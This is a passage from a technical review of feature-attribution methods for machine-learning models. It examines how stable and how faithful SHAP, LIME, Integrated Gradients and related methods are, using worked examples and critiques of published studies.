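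A group of features can be reliable even when their order is not. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, compared with about 30% for its top four. A user could reasonably report the six as a group without ranking them.

The measure looks at each feature's distribution separately, so it misses errors that are correlated across features. If three runs give two features scores of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), the second feature scores higher in every run, but the distributions overlap. The separation can also be large when neither feature reliably scores higher. Conti and colleagues point out that this can happen when two features have the same average but one varies much more than the other. If one standard deviation is 20 times the other, the separation is 0.94, which passes the threshold.

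Low k-stability can also be the correct result. In the running example, the two exact Shapley values are equal, so the separation is 0 no matter how many feature orders the user samples.

### Using noise as a yardstick

Variation between runs also matters in experiments that don't test repeatability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, from November 2026, examined how replacing exact ages with the midpoints of age ranges affects SHAP and LIME explanations. It used a random forest that predicts income from 12 features, and explained its predictions for the same 120 people each time.

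The study first measured what it calls the seed-noise floor, which is how much each method's results change when it is rerun on unmodified data. Kernel SHAP used 1,500 of the 4,096 possible subsets and 40 background examples, and LIME used 5,000 perturbed inputs. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. With 12 features, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.993, so most pairs of SHAP runs agreed almost completely. LIME's median could result from, for example, two swaps between features two places apart. LIME's score for age, as a share of all contributions, varied about five times as much as SHAP's.

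Grouping the ages changed SHAP's contribution for age by 2.4 to 59 times its noise in the six versions tested. LIME's contribution changed by more than its noise in only two of the six. Without the noise measurement, a researcher could have reported all six of LIME's changes as effects of the grouping. The study used the same random draws before and after grouping the ages but different draws to measure the noise, so a change smaller than the noise may still be real. However, a user who compared two ordinary runs of LIME could not detect it.

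The forest received different ages, so SHAP's larger response is not a sign of instability. The order of the features hardly changed for either method, and the top three were usually the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports the opposite pattern, in which contributions moved little but rankings often changed. A study that reports only changes in contributions or only changes in rankings can miss either pattern.

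SHAP varied much less between runs in the November study than in Hwang and colleagues' study, even though the November study used 40 background examples and Hwang and colleagues used 100. The models and datasets differ, but the design probably matters too. Hwang and colleagues drew a new background for each run. The November study describes the choice of subsets as the source of SHAP's randomness and appears to have kept the same 40 examples throughout. If so, the figure of 0.997 leaves out the variation a user would see from drawing a different 40 examples.

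### How much more sampling would help

Hwang and colleagues' tests with larger backgrounds help separate the two kinds of sampling in Kernel SHAP. The table shows how often the top three features differed between two runs. Every row covers FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds, and the last row also covers a simpler neural network and other ways of choosing the background.

| Dataset | Features | Subsets used | Background examples | Different top three |
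|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | all 256 | 100 | 30% |
| Diabetes | 8 | all 256 | all 313 | 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | all 1,024 | 100 | 49% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | all 1,024 | 1,600 | 19% |
| German Credit | 16 | 1,024 of 65,536 | 100 | 28% |
| German Credit | 16 | 1,024 of 65,536 | all 790 | about 9–13% |

On the diabetes data, SHAP's attributions stopped varying between runs when it used every feature subset and every training example. On German Credit, some variation remained even when SHAP used every training example as background, because it still had to sample the subsets. Increasing only the number of subsets or only the number of background examples may therefore help little if most of the variation comes from the other.

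The number of features matters mainly because each added feature doubles the number of subsets. In a test on heart arrhythmia data with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues again used 1,024 subsets, fewer than four per feature. They limited each explanation to ten features, and two runs typically shared about five. The top three differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons.

Changing the version of SHAP does not remove the instability. Permutation SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from orderings of the features, showed much the same pattern of small changes in contributions and frequent changes in ranking. When the 100 background examples were chosen to resemble the full dataset, the top feature on Give Me Some Credit changed in 32.0% of comparisons, down from 42.9%.

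Using more samples is often practical for a single decision. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 predictions with 100 background examples on one graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per prediction. If the time grows in proportion to the number of background examples, using 1,600 would take about two and a half minutes per prediction. A lender could do this for an applicant who disputes a refusal, but explaining all 9,000 predictions would take about 16 days.

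LIME users can estimate the number of samples they need from a small first run. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give an interval for each contribution. In one of their examples, 100 perturbed inputs left the intervals overlapping, so it was unclear which feature was most important. With 2,000, one feature was clearly ahead. After S perturbed inputs, the number of additional ones needed is approximately

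G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/q)²] − S

Here s² is the surrogate's weighted average squared error, π̄ is the average weight of the perturbed inputs, and q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The paper calls W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the estimate to either end. If S = 100, s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, a margin of 0.1 on either side requires about 54 perturbed inputs beyond the first 100. A margin of 0.05 requires about 515 beyond the first 100, because halving the margin quadruples the total.

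Slack and colleagues also show that as the number of perturbed inputs grows, the uncertainty about the contributions shrinks to zero, but the surrogate's error settles at a level set by how much of the model's behavior a linear formula cannot capture.

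## Whether an exact and repeatable explanation can still be wrong

Some methods have no sampling error, and their inventors present this as an advantage. Barua and colleagues recommend Re3 partly because it matches the network's output and never changes between runs. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the explanations from its method, RENTT, as correct by design and deterministic.

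### The argument from the two tests

Set out in full, the argument from these properties to faithfulness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation that divides the output among the features must add up to the output.
2. If a method gives different attributions for the same model, input and settings, they cannot all be wholly right.
3. Therefore, an attribution that adds up to the output and comes out the same every time is faithful.

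Both premises are sound within limits. The first applies only to explanations presented as a division of the output, so it does not cover the gradient. The second implies that a method whose results vary cannot be exactly right on every run, but it can still be close each time. For example, Shapley values averaged over many random orders of the features vary only slightly between runs.

If we grant the premises, a surrogate that predicts 2.25 where the model outputs 3 has not correctly divided the 3, and a lender whose software gives two conflicting lists of principal reasons for one refusal has at least one wrong list. But the premises describe only two ways an explanation can go wrong, and an explanation that avoids both can still divide the right total incorrectly among the features.

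### A rule that passes for every model

Consider a rule that gives the whole difference from the baseline to whichever feature comes first in the data file:

φ₁ = f(x) − f(x'), and φ₂ = … = φ_d = 0

The attributions and the constant term f(x') always sum to f(x). The rule makes no random draws, so it returns the same attribution on every run. It works for any model and needs only two model evaluations, so it takes much less computation than exact Shapley values.

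The rule is also absurd, because it can attribute the output to a feature the model never uses. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ at the point (2, 1), with a baseline of zeros, it gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Reordering the columns of the data file would reverse the explanation without changing the model.

The rule passes because the tests constrain the attribution very little. Output reproduction gives one equation for the d unknown numbers in an attribution, so d − 1 of them remain free. In the running example, any pair of contributions (t, 3 − t) has the correct total. Determinism adds no equation, because it only requires the method to return the same numbers each time it is run on the same input.

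### What happens when we remove a feature

We can compare attributions in the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with how the output changes when we remove features by resetting them to their baseline value of 0. At the explained point (2, 1) the output is 3. Removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers it to 0, so the true drop is 3 in each case. The table shows the error when each attribution is used to predict these drops, with a minus sign where the prediction is too low.

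| Method | Attribution | Error for removing x₁ | Error for removing x₂ | Error for removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, constant −2 | (2, 3) | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Shapley values | (1.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2/3, 7/3) | −7/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| First-feature rule | (3, 0) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Removal of single features | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | +3 |

No attribution can have zero error in all three columns, because the single removals require contributions of 3 and 3, while the joint removal requires a total of 3. The first four methods all reproduce the output, each with its own constant term, but each gets at least one single removal wrong. Only the method whose contributions add up to 6 gets both single removals right.

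The first-feature rule correctly predicts the effect of two of the three removals, more than Shapley values or Integrated Gradients do. This is luck, since the network needs x₁ to produce any output. The rule also ties with the other two methods on average error. If the contributions add up to 3 and neither exceeds 3, the forecasts for the two single removals must fall short by 3 in total, however the method divides the output. Infidelity separates the three methods because it squares the errors. Averaged over the two single removals, it is 2.25 for Shapley values, 2.94 for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for the first-feature rule. The linear formula scores 0.5.

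Despite these errors, the Shapley values are calculated correctly. The 1.5 is a correct average over the orderings of the features, and it is false about the network only when someone reads it as the effect of removing one feature.

### Necessary conditions and tests that nothing fails

A defender of the two tests could reply that they should be taken as necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. Similarly, a balance sheet that doesn't balance certainly contains an error, even though balancing doesn't rule out false entries.

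This is a reasonable defence for explanations that people present as a division of the output, but neither test is necessary for faithfulness in general. The list (3, 3) and the gradient (1, 3) both fail to add up, but the list is exactly right about each single removal and the gradient is exactly right about small changes. Although an estimate from thousands of random orders varies between runs, it can be much closer to the Shapley values than the result of a deterministic method that computes something else.

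The tests are also hard to use for choosing between methods, because passing is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations are more likely to pass than unfaithful ones. Exact Shapley values, Integrated Gradients with enough steps and the first-feature rule pass both tests for every differentiable model, whether or not they describe it well. Passing is therefore no reason to prefer one of them over another. Comparing Re3 with LIME by residual and repeatability has the same weakness, since the first-feature rule would do just as well against LIME.

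Re3 has a better claim to faithfulness than the first-feature rule. Its formula correctly gives the network's output throughout a linear region, which anyone can check by running the network on other inputs in that region. The first-feature rule would fail this check, which is separate from the two tests.

### More requirements, and a limit on what they achieve

Adding a requirement called linearity excludes the first-feature rule. Suppose a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Linearity requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The first-feature rule violates linearity because it gives x₁ credit for what the other functions do. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy linearity and completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

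Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these two requirements together still leave some simple questions unanswered. Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value and the others stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it, and sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. For every complete and linear method,

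specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the attribution can do better in the worst case.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- The baseline has some values of the feature outside the interval of width 2δ. A baseline of zeros satisfies this if the explained value is more than δ from zero.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that follow either candidate behaviour inside the interval and continue outside it as simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. Linear models do not, and for them the usual methods do recover the behaviour.

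Two small networks with one feature show how the proof works. Let A(x) = ReLU(x) and B(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the explained point x = 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 1 for both. But at x = 1, increasing x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The attribution is the same, so the user cannot tell which network it came from. The problem remains if we add features that the networks ignore, because linearity requires x to keep the same attribution.

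A zero attribution can also mislead. The network 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x gets an attribution of 0 at x = 1, even though the output has a slope of −2 there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Shapley values alone are not enough to support that inference.

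The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that such readings are wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about the average case. They consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, draw the coefficient a from a standard normal distribution and explain the point x = 1. According to their proposition, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1.

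That condition is too weak. If n = 2 and the only baseline value is 0.8, then x² at the baseline is 0.64, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2, and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which happens about 2% of the time. The result does hold if the baseline values also average zero. With baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8, for example, the signs differ about 31% of the time. The choice of baseline can therefore greatly change how often the attribution has the wrong sign.

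The theorem does not apply to the linear formula read from a ReLU network. The formula's constant term is the collapsed bias D, not the baseline output, so the formula is exact but not complete in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues use. Its coefficients are the gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always sufficient to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature over a small enough interval. The formula works for this purpose because its slopes are correct, not because its terms add up to f(x).

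### Exact methods against inexact ones

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how much this matters for trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test inputs per dataset. One task was to tell whether the average output would be higher after raising a feature by up to 10% of its range than after lowering it. The other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

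SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one made of each feature's minimum. On some of the tabular tasks, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing. On images, every method was close to chance.

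LIME, which does not exactly reproduce the model's output and can give different results on each run, sometimes gave better answers than SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which do reproduce the output. The tasks favour LIME because they concern small changes, and this version of LIME drew its samples from a narrow band of noise around the explained point x. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare x with a baseline x' that may be far away. The experiment is good evidence against using the signs of their attributions to decide which way to move a feature, but not against using these methods to divide f(x) − f(x') among the features.

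Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough nearby inputs to answer it. Their example has ten pixels that may contain a watermark and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. If a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. Testing one feature at a time takes few evaluations, and in the running example a single one shows that halving x₂ lowers the output from 3 to 1.5.

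### Correlated features and retrained models

A second theorem, from May 2026, sounds as though it also rules out explanations that are faithful and repeatable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. They define these words as follows:

- **Faithful**: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
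- **Stable**: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete**: the ranking decides the order of every pair of features.

The proof is short. Suppose two features are correlated, and one training run produces a model with a larger attribution for the first feature, while another run produces a model with a larger attribution for the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it contradicts the attributions of one of them.

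None of the three words has its usual meaning in this debate. "Complete" has nothing to do with adding up to the output, "stable" refers to retraining and not to repeated runs on one model, and "faithful" takes the attributions themselves as the truth. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an exact and repeatable explanation of one fixed model is right. (The paper also summarises Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.)

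The theorem limits how far such an explanation generalises. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make identical predictions on it. At the point (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the exact attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Each attribution is correct for its own model, but neither shows that one feature predicts better than the other.

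Caraker and colleagues measured how stable feature rankings were across 50 boosted-tree models of a breast cancer dataset. They used Tree SHAP, which draws no random samples and whose attributions add up to the model's output. The worst perimeter and worst area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and the order of their average importance reversed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. A pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance reversed in only 2%. Each model had its own training and test data, which exaggerates the instability. When all the models used the same data, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

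Rerunning the explanation method on one model would reveal little of this. With a single neural network and 20 random backgrounds of 50 examples each, Kernel SHAP reversed 11% of the pairs more than a tenth of the time. With 20 retrained networks, it reversed 87% of the pairs that often.

The consequences could be serious for credit notices. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the main reason depended on which model the lender used. The researchers recommend averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over at least 25 models, which leads to ties between interchangeable features.

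This average better summarizes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it is a doubtful basis for a notice. A refused applicant is entitled to know the factors that the lender actually considered, and 24 of the 25 models had no part in the decision. For the same reason, the paper is misleading when it calls an audit of a single model a coin toss. Two auditors who reach opposite conclusions about two retrained models may both be right. An audit of the model in use should examine that model, though its findings may not hold after the next retraining.

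Caraker and colleagues also show that a fixed total can make the ranking of features less reliable. Suppose m contributions have equal variance σ² and must add up to the same total every time. If one is too high, the others must be too low, which widens the gaps between them. The difference between two contributions then has a variance of 2σ²·m/(m − 1), compared with 2σ² if they varied independently. With two features, the variance doubles. This is why a Shapley estimate from one random order always puts the two features of the running example 3 apart, although their exact values are equal.

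### Models with known answers

If neither test can establish faithfulness, we can instead explain a model for which we already know the right answer. Researchers have often trained a network on artificial data whose labels depend on known features, but they cannot be sure that the network uses those features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the label depended on objects at the centre and at the edge of an image. The trained network was 100% accurate on its training data even though it ignored the objects at the centre.

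They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and it finds the most common colour among patches on a plain background. One part of the network detects each colour and another counts its pixels. Every pixel in a patch matters, and pixels of the same colour matter equally. Pixels of the target colour raise its probability, and pixels of the other colours lower it.

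An attribution method that fails on a simple, hand-built network is hard to trust elsewhere. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks that builds on DeepLIFT, found the right pixels but gave positive scores to some and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A check of the residual could easily miss such errors, because they can cancel. Zhang and colleagues claim only that failure is informative, since a method that passes on one hand-built network may still be unfaithful to others.

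RENTT converts a trained network into a decision tree that computes the same outputs, and reads each feature's importance from the network's weights. Monke and colleagues used these values as the reference for judging explanations from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown (which adds features one at a time). These methods' explanations differed from RENTT's, and the differences grew in more complex cases. Only RENTT matched the right answer in cases where the researchers knew it independently.

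Monke and colleagues call RENTT's values the ground truth, but the conversion guarantees only that the tree and the network have the same outputs. Turning the tree into one number per feature requires a further choice. In the running example, the linear formula and the Shapley values give different contributions, so if either is the reference, the other is marked wrong. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison can favour whichever one its designers prefer. A less disputable use of their method is to explain both the network and the equivalent tree with SHAP or LIME. If the two explanations differ by more than sampling error, they depend on how the model is written as well as on what it computes.

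Islam and colleagues faced the same choice in their study of flight delays. They generated synthetic data that resembled confidential aviation records, trained a boosted-tree model on it, and compared SHAP and LIME with a reference method called AddCBR. This method multiplies each feature by a weight obtained from the model, and scales the products by

γ = ŷ / Σ xⱼωⱼ

where ŷ is the prediction and ωⱼ is the weight of feature j. The scaling makes the reference add up to the prediction whatever the weights are. In the running example, weights of (1, 1) give (2, 1), and weights of (1, 3) give (1.2, 1.8). Both add up to 3, so the quality of the reference depends entirely on the weights. Islam and colleagues therefore also deleted features and checked the effect on the model's predictions, which is more relevant evidence than the exact total.

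They report that SHAP performs well in this setting, and they expected LIME to do worse because it standardises the feature values. One of their measures is the coefficient of quartile variation, (Q₃ − Q₁)/(Q₃ + Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of a set of attributions. This coefficient measures relative spread, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change it. Two methods with similar coefficients may therefore assign different sizes to each contribution.

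### Removal scores and the choice of baseline

Most trained networks have no reference answer to check an explanation against, so researchers remove features and see how the output changes. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applies this test to a network that identifies faults in electrical voltage from a signal of 640 measurements. It compares LIME and Kernel SHAP with occlusion, which replaces one stretch of the signal at a time with zeros. It also tests a Bayesian version that averages occlusion over 100 slightly different copies of the network. The table gives the results for 300 signals.

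| Method | Model runs or samples | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 74 | 0.294 | 0.450 | 0.220 |
| Bayesian occlusion (mean) | 7,400 | 0.263 | 0.461 | 0.159 |
| LIME | 128 | 0.293 | 0.451 | 0.052 |
| Kernel SHAP | 128 | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.025 |

Deletion removes the most relevant parts of the signal first and averages the remaining probability. Insertion starts from an empty signal and restores those parts first. The last column compares each method's scores with the drop in probability from removing a single stretch.

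Kernel SHAP's constraints make its contributions add up to the right total, yet it had the worst deletion score and almost no correlation with the single removals. Chen and colleagues conclude that the occlusion methods perform best on faithfulness, but the comparison is uneven. Bayesian occlusion used 58 times as many model runs as Kernel SHAP had samples. Kernel SHAP estimated contributions for 40 blocks of the signal from 128 masks, so its poor scores may come from too few samples. The last column also favours occlusion because it measures nearly the same thing that occlusion computes.

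Plain occlusion is the fairer comparison because it used only 74 runs. Its deletion score was about the same as LIME's, and its insertion score was the lowest of the four. Its advantage is therefore mostly in the column that resembles its own calculation. Even there, the correlation was only 0.220, possibly because Chen and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, which would make a stretch count as highly relevant even if removing it raised the probability.

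The study also contains an example of how the baseline can hide a feature. One of the faults is an interruption, during which the voltage falls almost to zero. Replacing that stretch with zeros hardly changes the signal, so occlusion gives a low score to the part that defines the fault.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a standard image classifier and several ways of replacing pixels, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffling. The ranking of the methods by deletion, including which appeared best, depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a preferred method.

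The problem arises even for linear models. Picard and colleagues prove that if the evaluator replaces features with zeros, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion score. If the evaluator adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 10), setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 10, so x₂ matters more. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 to x₁ changes the output by 1.5 on average, while adding it to x₂ changes the output by 0.5, so x₁ matters more. Both rankings correctly describe the same model, but for different changes to the input.

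Insertion gave more consistent rankings because, on average, 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the score may mostly reflect how the classifier handles strange images. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose designing a replacement image for each classifier, one that the classifier treats as containing no features. This improved the tradeoff but did not eliminate it.

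With some baselines, removal tests cannot show that the first-feature rule is wrong. If we explain the running example at (2, 1) with a baseline of (1, 1), removing x₁ lowers the output from 3 to 2, and removing x₂ changes nothing because x₂ is already at its baseline value. The rule gives (1, 0), which predicts every removal correctly. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also give (1, 0), so no removal test with this baseline can distinguish them from the rule. An evaluator would have to change x₂ to discover that the rule ignores it.
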